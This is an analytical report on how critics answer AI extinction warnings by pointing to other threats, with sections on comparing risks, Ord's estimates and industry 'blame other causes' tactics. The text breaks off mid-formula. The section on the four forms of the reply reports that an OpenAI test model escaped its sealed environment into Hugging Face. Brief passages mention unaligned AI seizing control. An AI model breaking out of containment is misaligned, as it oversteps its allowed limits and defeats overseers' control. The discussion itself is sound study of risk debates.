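# The reply that the real threat lies elsewhere, and how to weigh well-studied risks against speculative ones

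## The reply that the real threat lies elsewhere, and the terms for comparing risks

People often answer a warning about one danger by saying that the real danger, or the bigger one, is something else. This report calls that answer the elsewhere reply. It turns up wherever people disagree about safety, because time and money are limited and there is nearly always another danger to spend them on. The person making the reply may have a sound point about priorities, or may merely be changing the subject, which leaves the original danger as large as it was.

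This reply often appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines*. Both have held senior posts at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so neither was neutral. They thought it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. They also argued that anyone who dismisses a possible catastrophe needs very good grounds for thinking it improbable, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had such grounds.

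The quarrel resumed, much louder, in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes two of his former colleagues in support. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Reporters then asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction. According to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), he had none, but was concerned that the United States might lose the AI race to China.

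Outside AI, the reply is often settled policy. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of asteroids. A large impact could end the human species, and large impacts have happened before, yet societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids. The essay's explanation, which few people find evasive, is that a strike is improbable and that a major effort against it would draw resources away from more pressing problems such as climate change.

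The AI warnings made claims about how AI ranks against other dangers. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", and the 2023 statement called for AI risk to be one of the world's priorities. Naming a rival danger is a fair way to contest those rankings, but it is a much weaker answer to the plainer claim that the danger exists and deserves some work.

### Four forms of the reply

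The most common form of this reply is that a bigger threat exists. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay that appeared the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic then under way, the prospect of nuclear war over Ukraine, or climate change. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes an unusual version of the argument. He thinks that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and stronger, and that the resulting concentration of power is itself highly dangerous. Anyone who argues from a bigger threat should compare the two dangers on one scale and give some reason to think that work on one takes away from work on the other.

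A critic can also blame a different cause without disputing the size of the danger. Earlier in 2026, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, an online data platform. Many press reports described a model gone rogue. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, blames the company instead. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the test ran with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off and that the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Her account seems to explain well how the breach became possible. But the model still found and used the route, so poor security alone does not rule out a problem with the model.

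The complaint that a danger is too far off usually combines a claim about timing with a claim about evidence. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that the risks of AI are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". The word "now" is about timing, while "real" and "science fiction" are about whether the later danger is believable. Richards and colleagues separate the two claims more carefully. They argue that unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone forecasts, which makes it impractical to plan around distant scenarios, and that the development of a dangerous AI would pass through visible stages at which people could intervene. That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it weakens as the expected dates get closer. By September 2026 some of the people building the systems were talking about the next few years, so a critic who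 relied on distance in 2023 would have to make the case again.

Trump's answer is the form of the reply that treats a different actor as the real danger. Biddle (2026) opens *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* in the same way, complaining that hardly anyone asks the US Department of Defense about extinction. Biddle cites a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force before the error was discovered. Biddle contrasts this with "imaginary" doomsdays, but someone worried about AI could cite the same incident as support, because a language model misled people who controlled weapons. Whether it counts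 as an AI danger or a military one depends on how the speaker separates the two.

Writers mix these forms freely. In the column, Ball names fraud and deepfakes as the present dangers and bad security as the true cause of the hack, and evidence that settles one of those points may not bear on the other. Because there is almost always some other danger to point to, the elsewhere reply can become a fully general counterargument, which people can use to discount any conclusion they dislike.

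### Relative privation

The fallacy of relative privation is the mistake of dismissing a problem because worse problems exist. An emergency room nurse commits it by sending a patient with a broken arm home because the man in the next bed is having a heart attack. A nurse who treats the heart attack first and the arm an hour later makes the same comparison without committing the fallacy. The comparison can justify the order of treatment, but the arm still needs to be treated.

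By that test, Richards and colleagues do not commit the fallacy. They say outright that research on existential risk from AI should continue, and they object only to making that risk a global priority on a level with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also argue that people have to choose between risks because governments pass a limited number of laws a year, and researchers and the public have limited attention. *Nature* comes closer to the fallacy in its headline, which told people to stop talking about one risk because of others. A charitable reader could answer that the editorial was objecting to a risk it considered unreal, since it contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks". Anyone who thinks a risk unreal can dismiss it without comparing it to anything. But that defence carries a heavier burden of proof, because the critic must show that the danger is negligible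 rather than just that something else is worse.

### Terms for comparing risks

One example illustrates most of the terms. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch because cold weather had stiffened the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the supplier had argued for a delay the day before, but managers overruled them.

*Probability* is how likely a harm is, either per event or over a stated period. Price and Connelly recall that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about one such failure in 100 launches.

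*Severity* is how much harm follows if the event happens. The shuttle had no escape system, so losing the vehicle meant that all seven crew members would die.

*Expected loss* puts the two together:

expected loss = probability × severity

The engineers' figure gives 1/100 × 7, or 0.07 expected deaths per launch, while the managers' figure gives 0.00007. Nobody disputed the severity, so the thousandfold difference came entirely from the probability.

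*Tractability* is the share of a problem that a given increase in effort would remove. Waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the danger from frozen seals, but it would have delayed the launch.

*Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem already receives, as with the relatively small sums that go to asteroid deflection.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, but COVID-19 was not one, even though it killed millions.

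A probability means little without the period it covers. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for a decade. If a 10% chance recurred in each of ten decades, it would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so his figure and someone else's 10% for the century describe very different levels of danger.

Expected loss gives odd results when the stakes are extreme. Price and Connelly propose the risk of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. It is unclear what the AI equivalent of one flight would be. Even at that rate, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, more than ten thousand times the figure for a shuttle launch. Richards and colleagues point out that if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss,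 any probability above zero yields an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can no longer rank risks. They are right, but counting only the people now alive makes the loss finite, so the probability matters again.

Some critics would rather not argue over numbers. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that critics should challenge the framing instead, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and presented its own staff as the natural authorities. That is a good reason to ask where an estimate came from, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is, and anyone dividing a budget still has to judge that.

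Risks also differ in the kind of evidence behind them. We estimate the probability of a *well-studied risk* from records, measurements or tested models. For a *speculative risk*, we rely mainly on arguments and analogies, because nothing like it has happened. Either kind can be large or small. Smoking is well studied and kills vast numbers of people, while asteroid impact is fairly well studied and very unlikely to end humanity this century. People who call a danger "speculative" often mean that it is small, but that claim needs a separate argument.

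### Ord's estimates

The best-known attempt to put very different dangers on one scale is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | about 1 in 10,000 |
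| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values) | about 1 in 10 |
| All causes together | about 1 in 6 |

The total includes some causes that the table leaves out, including a 1 in 30 chance for unforeseen human-made dangers. AI alone accounts for well over half of the total, and natural hazards add very little. Humanity has survived natural hazards for a very long time, which is strong evidence that the risk per century is low. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) concludes from Ord's argument that people shouldn't worry much about them.

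Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from either nuclear war or climate change. Taken at face value, these figures count against answering a worry about AI by pointing to either of the other two. But the table covers only existential catastrophe. It leaves out a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left a civilization able to recover, and it leaves out every death from an ordinary pandemic. Someone who says that climate change is the bigger threat may have in mind suffering that Ord did not mean to count, and the two sides can then argue at length about different questions.

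Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise. He writes that they should show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. AI would still rank above nuclear war with that much error, since AI at its lowest would be 1 in 30 and nuclear war at its highest 3 in 1,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a broadly admiring commentary, calls a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for such a subject and raises, half in jest, the possibility of a factor of 10 to 50. At 50 the order could flip, with AI as low as 1 in 500 and nuclear war as high as 1 in 20. The commentary also points out that the error for AI is lopsided, since a risk estimated at 1 in 10 could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

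The scope of "unaligned AI" is also in some doubt. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, but he mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power as further threats. According to the commentary, it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate covers these, or AI that destabilizes nuclear strategy, which is close to what Biddle describes. Anyone who uses these figures to compare AI with nuclear war first has to decide which category such a case belongs in.

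The evidence behind the estimates is very uneven. Those for asteroids draw on observations and fairly well-established models, though even these are imperfect guides to the chance of an existential catastrophe. The case for AI risk rested mostly on argument, and Ord concedes that it is the most speculative case he makes for any major risk in the book. He still ranks AI highest, arguing that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

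## Why the reply can be turned against any safety concern

On the day before *Challenger* launched, a NASA manager could have told the worried engineers that traffic was a bigger danger. Traffic killed more than a hundred Americans on an average day in 1986, and the shuttle carried seven people, so he would have been right. But road deaths had no bearing on whether the seals would hold in freezing weather. The manager could have given the same answer to a warning about a cracked fuel tank, or to a made-up one.

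That makes the reply a fully general counterargument. *List of Fully General Counterarguments*, a post on a rationality forum, collects many others, such as "life is complicated" and "everybody is entitled to his own opinion". Even people interested in clear thinking can use them without noticing. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007) that learning about common biases won't bring people closer to the truth if they apply that knowledge only to beliefs they already dislike.

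### The substitution test

One way to spot a reply that could be used against any safety concern is to keep its wording and substitute a different hazard. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired an international report on AI safety, does this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject would take public attention away from the harm AI already does to human rights. He answers that hardly anyone tells campaigners to stop talking about climate change for the sake of exploited child workers, or to keep quiet about its long-term effects so that everyone can concentrate on adapting to the short-term ones.

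If the reply works equally well for every hazard, it contains no information about any of them. Richards and colleagues' point that an asteroid strike is improbable is informative, because the same claim would be false of an influenza pandemic.

The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is a good example of addressing a concern before turning to other priorities. It challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI, and only then suggests that doubts about speculative threats may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. A reader who rejects the challenge would have to say what is wrong with it.

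*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) mixes the two kinds of argument. It quotes a critic who places "the real danger" in the present, in the hands of a few companies, and one could say much the same about almost any industry. It also argues that AI had shown no sign of improving itself or pursuing its own goals against people's wishes. These claims are specific to AI, so they can be wrong, and somebody has to recheck them as the systems change.

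The test has a limit because fully general counterarguments sometimes have true conclusions, as a commenter on the list of them observed. Road safety may well have deserved more money in 1986. The list also includes the accusation of using a fully general counterargument, since people can make it against anyone. Another commenter replied that the accusation is fine when it is true. That seems right, but whoever makes it should be ready to carry out the substitution.

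### If only the worst danger counts

Many people who reply that the real threat lies elsewhere seem to assume that we may neglect a danger whenever a bigger one exists. On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics are a bigger existential risk than nuclear war, so by this rule we could neglect nuclear war. He puts the risk from unaligned AI higher still, so we could neglect engineered pandemics too. Almost nobody would accept the result of applying the rule consistently. We would work only on the biggest danger, and everything else, from vaccines to smoke alarms, would have to wait until someone had dealt with that danger.

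The problem gets worse when people disagree about which danger is biggest. Suppose three ministers share a safety budget. One thinks the worst danger is nuclear war, another pandemics, and the third climate change. If a minister can block spending on any danger by naming a bigger one, each can block spending on the other two's priorities, and the budget stays unspent even though they all agree that all three dangers are serious.

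Someone making this reply can also keep naming rivals, with no natural point at which to stop. *Whataboutisms* (Bowell, 2023) quotes responses to a video of a Ukrainian father saying goodbye to his children as they left the war zone. One person asked about fathers and children in Syria, Palestine, Yemen, Bosnia, Kashmir and Cuba, and another added the Uyghurs in China. *What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) gives a domestic example in which Tamir wants a dishwasher. Ronda reasonably asks about the price, the heat in the kitchen and the difficulty of installation, then moves on to the noise, the water, the residue on the glasses and the loss of time spent drying dishes together. Each question may be trivial, but the number of them starts to look like a case against the dishwasher.

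Casey and Aikin also point out that nobody can rank bad things without examining each one separately. This weakens the case for using a bigger threat as a reason to stop *studying* a smaller one, because the judgement that it is smaller came from studying it. The problem is greatest for speculative risks, where early estimates are often poor and more research could greatly change a danger's ranking.

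Comparing dangers is still useful when the question is where some particular money or work should go.

### Four premises

To get from "the real threat is elsewhere" to "so we should do less about this one", a person needs all of the following to be true:

1. The other threat is larger.
2. Work on the two threats draws on the same limited resources.
3. Whatever we take away from this threat would actually go to the other one.
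4. It would do more good there.

All four hold in a simple case. Suppose a city's fire department can make 400 inspections a year. Fires kill about eight people a year in old apartment blocks and about one in offices. On average, inspecting an apartment block prevents 0.01 deaths and inspecting an office prevents 0.001. After an office fire makes the news, a councillor asks for 100 office inspections, and the fire chief replies that the real danger is in the apartment blocks.

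The chief is right. Apartment fires kill more people, the same inspectors would make either set of visits, and the chief sets the schedule, so a visit not made to an office will go to an apartment block. Moving 100 visits from apartment blocks to offices would save 0.1 lives in offices and lead to one more death in apartments.

But suppose the inspectors had already visited every apartment block that year, and a second visit would find almost nothing. Then the councillor would be right, even though apartment fires remained the larger danger. People often argue most about the size of a threat, but it is a fairly poor guide to what the next visit will achieve.

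Even the claim that another risk is larger needs more care than it usually gets. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes a speaker who considers biological risk the greater concern. The speaker argues that extinction by AI would be less bad because a biological catastrophe would kill everything on Earth, and the planet would not have time to produce anything more meaningful. This argument compares only severity. To show that biological risk is larger in expected loss, the speaker would also need to say how likely each catastrophe is.

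The premises look much weaker in a case from *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. If someone opposed the vetoed bill because deepfakes were the real danger, it is hard to see how the veto helped deepfake victims, since the state was able to legislate on deepfakes anyway and a veto doesn't move money from one programme to another. The opponent would also still have to show that deepfakes were the larger threat.

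Newsom himself gave reasons specific to the bill. He said it could burden the state's AI companies and that smaller, specialized models might prove just as disruptive as the big ones. People can at least argue about whether those reasons are good.

### The Distraction Argument

Most critics of AI doom say that talk of extinction is a distraction but don't explain how. Swoboda and his co-authors collected versions of this complaint from the popular press, including the *Nature* editorial, and rebuilt it as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk has four effects on money, public debate and lawmaking. The second is that, if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harm AI does today.

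They then asked whether each alleged effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment grew: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the worry | Not necessarily, since money can support work on both kinds of risk |
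| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Probably not; executives already had power, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down | Lobbying for self-regulation could |
| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence; Google's chief executive called outputs from its image generator "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline | Doubtful; OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used contracts to stop staff reporting safety risks to regulators | Somewhat, if companies also play down present harms |
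| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Not in their examples, such as California's deepfake laws and President Biden's executive order | Doubtful; Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk | In principle, if new rules applied only to future systems |

The inference from these effects to distraction is also weak. Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, because interest in one AI risk can lead people to others. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce that risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims behind the Distraction Argument are "largely unsupported".

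That verdict seems fair, although some of the evidence for it is thin. Finding no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment is weaker than finding evidence that it doesn't. One embarrassed company and one American state are too few to show much about the general pattern. The paper also cites steady or growing interest in AI ethics, measured by web searches and continued funding for organizations that work on it, but interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

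Experiments can address that question more directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no distraction among individual readers of news headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether such narratives distract from immediate harms in funding and regulation.

### A dispute about who deserves a hearing

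Steven Byrnes, who is very worried about extinction from AI, thinks the literal version of the argument is too weak to be what people mean. Nobody complains that concern about police incompetence distracts from police corruption. If stories about incompetent officers attract readers, newspapers will probably print more stories about corrupt ones too. Yet an American on the left could naturally say that fighting drug cartels is a distraction from methadone clinics and poverty reduction.

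Byrnes explains the difference by looking at who supports each cause. The people who complain about police incompetence are mostly the same people who complain about corruption, so a success on either issue makes them more influential on both. Supporters of a military campaign against the cartels and supporters of methadone clinics oppose each other on almost everything, so any success for one group is a setback for the other.

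Byrnes suspects something similar happens with AI. If a government acted against extinction risk, it would in effect be admitting that the best-known advocates for doing so, such as Yudkowsky, had been right and that critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had been wrong. People might then take the advocates more seriously on other subjects, and the critics less seriously. On this account, "X distracts from Y" is often a dispute over the status of two groups, though Byrnes doesn't think anyone consciously reasons this way.

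One reader objected that the police comparison assumes too much. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd is more like a police reformer who wakes up to newspapers full of warnings about officers possessed by demons. The reformer could reasonably call the demons a distraction from corruption, and would want to say so even to friends who were worried about demons. Byrnes answered that a reformer who felt some sympathy for them would be more diplomatic, and would try to direct their anger at the police towards corruption.

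Both may be right. Rivalry could explain the hostile tone of the AI debate, while the critics' disbelief explains what they are saying. Bengio similarly allows that he would understand the objection if the people asking him to keep quiet had a strong argument that an AI catastrophe was impossible.

### Conflicts of interest

The critics' best case holds even if extinction is a plausible risk. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) starts with the people giving the warnings, many of whom lead technology companies that profit from AI. It argues that relying on such companies for ethical guidance creates a conflict of interest, which it defines as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to distort someone's judgement about what they are supposed to be judging.

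The conflict need not be financial or even conscious. The most powerful AI companies are in rich Western countries and may share the assumptions of the people around them. The paper cites a 2019 survey of guidelines for ethical AI in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles, while African and South American countries did not appear.

The paper then asks who would lose out if the warnings were given priority. It raises the worry that concern for distant generations could be used to justify sacrificing the interests of people alive now, particularly the poor. It quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's mocking summary of the logic: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" Here the reply that the real threat lies elsewhere is used to dismiss malaria. The paper also reports that William MacAskill, a leading defender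 of giving priority to the long-term future, concedes that his view favours moving resources from present concerns such as global poverty towards preventing existential risks. His concession is probably the critics' strongest evidence, because he has no reason to exaggerate the trade-off.

They also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI development because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. This assumes that those dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential. They call the assumption plausible, but Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change contradict it.

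Even if the assumption is right, we could remove the inconsistency by doing more about the other dangers. Bowell gives the example of a boy called Billy, who makes the same mistake when he refuses to tidy his room because his father hasn't asked his brother to tidy an equally messy one. Billy may have a fair complaint about his father, but his room is still messy. Bowell also describes a sound argument of this type. A writer in New Zealand asked why the country had welcomed Ukrainians when it had been slower to help refugees from other wars, and concluded that it should take in more refugees from those wars.

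Jecker and colleagues end up close to that position. They recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside present harms. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), their short companion piece, is blunter and says that a better place to begin is the growing power of the technology giants. This is a persuasive complaint about who gets to set the agenda, but it doesn't give us an estimate of the danger.

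### What a motive can tell us

A suspect motive should change how much we learn from what a person says. Suppose a reader's prior probability for some danger is 1%, and an expert then warns that the danger is real. If this expert would give a warning in 80% of cases where a danger is real and in 8% of cases where it isn't, the warning is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, and the probability rises to about 9%.

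Now suppose the expert earns a fee for every warning and would have given this one whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence of danger, so the probability stays at 1%. Learning about the fee removes the support the warning seemed to provide, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal, and it doesn't affect evidence from anyone else. *Failing to Engage*, a chapter in an open textbook on reasoning, makes a related point about dishonest speakers: if we dismiss an argument because of who gave it, we haven't checked whether its premises are true or whether they support the conclusion.

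A known motive is therefore a good reason to look for independent evidence. Even if we ignored every warning from people who work for AI companies, we would still have warnings from academics such as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) names as one of the leading voices. Price accepts that motives matter when they bear on the credibility of the advice. Otherwise, he thinks decision-makers should try to filter out attacks on the messenger, especially because the attackers often have interests of their own. When the engineers recommended delaying *Challenger*, one shuttle manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. His schedule was a reason to distrust his impatience, but the evidence that he was wrong about the seals came from the effect of the cold on them.

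Anyone can be accused of holding a view because it suits them. *Nature*'s editors suggested that fear of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Bengio says that people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in racing ahead. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* attributes the whole discussion of existential risk to male status anxiety. Byrnes's theory about rival groups is also a claim about motives, and neither side can use it to settle whether AI is dangerous.

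Scott Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) shows how easy these explanations are to produce. People might support a colony on the moon because they grew up on science fiction, or because aerospace companies want the contracts. They might oppose it because they distrust technology, or because they can't bear to wait decades for results. Scientific American's *The Bias Within The Bias* describes a "bias blind spot" that makes this worse by leading people to think that everyone else is prone to errors of reasoning but they themselves are not.

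Alexander still thinks it is fair to raise a bias in some cases, such as when the listener doesn't know that a drug's manufacturer ran the study supporting it. It also helps to quantify the bias or point to a less biased source. By those standards, "AI companies want money" is a weak point because everybody already knows it. The survey of ethics guidelines is a better one because it measures who was left out.

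Risto Uuk, for example, co-wrote the paper on the Distraction Argument and works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His affiliation is worth knowing, and it might prompt a reader to check whether the paper's examples are too convenient. But that check means examining the premises, which the reader could have done without knowing where Uuk works.

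### Questions to ask

Someone who says that the real threat lies elsewhere may be able to turn the reply into a claim that others can test. The following questions should help:

- How much harm would each danger do, over the same period, and how likely is it? Someone comparing deaths this year with extinction this century needs to say so.
- Which budget, staff or legislative time do the two dangers share? "Society's attention" is too vague to check, whereas a ministry's research fund has accounts.
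- If work on the first danger stopped tomorrow, who would decide what happened to the money? It would be worth finding out where that person sent it the last time a programme closed.
- What would the next million dollars achieve in each place?
- Does the reply contain anything that would become false if we put a different hazard in it?
- What would the speaker have to learn about the first danger to change their mind? If the answer is "nothing", they are not really comparing the two.

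## When another cause is real but the first one still counts

In 1992 British American Tobacco responded to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer by calling cancer "a very complex disease" and listing other factors linked to it, including diet, viruses, heredity, stress and exposures at work. Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2022), in *Manufacturing doubt*, later tested this text on the public alongside a statement from Britain's National Health Service, which attributes more than 70% of lung cancer cases to smoking. Some workplace exposures do cause lung cancer, including asbestos, which many people breathed in. But smoking causes it too, and the existence of other causes doesn't make cigarettes any safer.

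### What industries have funded and argued

Companies in many industries have responded to warnings in this way. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications on how corporations try to influence science in eight sectors, including tobacco, alcohol, mining and pharmaceuticals. In all eight, companies had funded what they call "safe" research, which may be sound but is on a subject that can't hurt the company. For instance, when independent scientists began to link smoking with cancer, tobacco companies paid for studies of hormones and "nervous tension" as other possible causes.

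One of the model's seven kinds of safe research is research that "suggests causes of harm other than that of the corporate product or practice". Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, looked for all seven kinds in the work of a foundation that the tobacco company Philip Morris International launched in 2017 with a pledge of nearly a billion dollars. They collected more than 700 items over four years and found every kind. One paper partly blamed the persistence of smoking on a lack of ambition in public health. Another explained tobacco use by conditioning, genetics, social surroundings and nicotine dependence, and left out anything tobacco companies do. The second paper is fairly weak evidence on its own, since a scientist with no ties to the industry could have given the same explanation. It looks more suspicious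 given the foundation's agreement with Philip Morris, which made the money conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction" rather than tobacco control more broadly.

Research that companies pay for can be good. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola funded and publicized work on exercise and obesity. Scientific critics objected that even accurate research on exercise moves the blame away from sugary drinks, but they did not accuse anyone of fraud. In the mid-20th century, the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. Historians who examined the sugar case found mainstream researchers doing high-quality work.

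In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies direct attention away from the design of a product and towards the behaviour of its users. They cite a study in which Facebook argued that users were more responsible than the algorithm for political polarization. Users and algorithms affect each other, so both could matter a great deal. Asking which is more responsible assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

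It is hard to know how common the tactic is. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, identified 28 ways of manufacturing doubt and found "Blame Other Causes" in four of the five groups they studied. But they chose the five partly because each was already a well-documented case, so the figure is weak evidence about industry in general.

Companies also make the argument in public. Petticrew, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *‘Nothing can be done until everything is done’*, studied how the food, soft drink, alcohol and gambling industries talk about complexity. They searched the websites of trade associations and industry-funded charities, two trade publications and the reports of parliamentary health committees. The industries repeatedly argued that a problem such as obesity has too many interacting causes to blame on one product, and that a tax or a regulation is therefore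 too simple to work.

The best figures come from a World Health Organization consultation on alcohol. Of 37 submissions from producers of beer, wine and spirits, 20 mentioned the complexity of the problem and 25 argued against "one-size-fits-all" solutions. Petticrew's team did not count how often health charities used the same language, so we can't tell how distinctive it is of the industry. The team searched for passages about complexity, so their other examples illustrate the argument but don't show how common it is.

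Petticrew and colleagues agree that public health problems are complex, but they call the premise that a complex problem needs a complex solution the "complexity fallacy". Smoking has many social and economic causes, and governments can still restrict cigarette advertising without dealing with the rest. The researchers' most persuasive evidence is what the industries themselves proposed. McDonald's chief executive called obesity complex and then recommended better communication about balanced diets. The Portman Group, which represents the British alcohol industry on social responsibility, told the European Commission that health warning labels don't work, and in the same document recommended labels with messages such as "Please enjoy responsibly". Neither proposal would be enough if complex problems needed complex solutions.

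*Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019) compared what 23 organizations funded by the alcohol industry told readers about drinking in pregnancy with what 19 public health bodies told them. The p value in the last column is the chance of a gap at least this large, in the direction the researchers expected, if the two kinds of organization didn't really differ.

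| What the organization did | Industry-funded (of 23) | Public health (of 19) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed other causes of harm in pregnancy | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Emphasized uncertainty | 7 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Gave information on fetal alcohol syndrome | 10 | 17 | 0.003 |
| Stated that no amount of alcohol is safe at any stage | 16 | 18 | 0.04 |

The result for other causes is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, which Lim and colleagues attribute to the small number of websites. They have much stronger evidence that industry-funded bodies left information out and emphasized doubt, but no direct evidence of what anyone intended.

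One of the four, the Canadian organization Educ'alcool, reminded readers that "alcohol is never the only factor involved" in a baby's development. A mother's diet and general health do matter, but there would be no cases of fetal alcohol syndrome if no pregnant woman drank. If poor nutrition makes the syndrome more likely among babies whose mothers drink, better food would prevent some of those same cases. Alcohol would then be responsible for 100% of cases and poor nutrition for some further percentage, and the total would exceed 100% because some cases count under both causes.

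### How shares of a harm can exceed 100%

Tobacco companies also promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. In 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published a large study of American insulation workers, who handled asbestos, and compared their death rates with those of other men. The rounded results were:

| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
|---|---|
| Neither asbestos nor smoking | 11 |
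| Asbestos only | 58 |
| Smoking only | 123 |
| Both | 602 |

If the men in the last row had never worked with asbestos, they would have had the ordinary smokers' rate of 123 instead of 602, so removing asbestos would have prevented 479 deaths, or about 80%. If they had worked with asbestos but never smoked, their rate would have been 58. Removing smoking would therefore have prevented 544 deaths, or about 90%, and the two shares add up to 170%.

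To see why, split the 602 deaths into four parts:

- 11 would have happened anyway.
- 47 are what asbestos adds on its own (58 − 11).
- 112 are what smoking adds on its own (123 − 11).
- The remaining 432 happen only when a man has both exposures.

Removing asbestos prevents the 47 and the 432, and removing smoking prevents the 112 and the same 432, because taking away either exposure is enough to prevent those 432 deaths. There is no correct way to divide them between the tobacco company and the asbestos company. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review that covers the 1979 study, likewise concludes that nobody can divide the joint effect between smoking and asbestos.

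The shares don't always exceed 100%. If R is the death rate with both exposures, A the rate with asbestos alone and S the rate with smoking alone, the two shares are:

(R − S)/R and (R − A)/R

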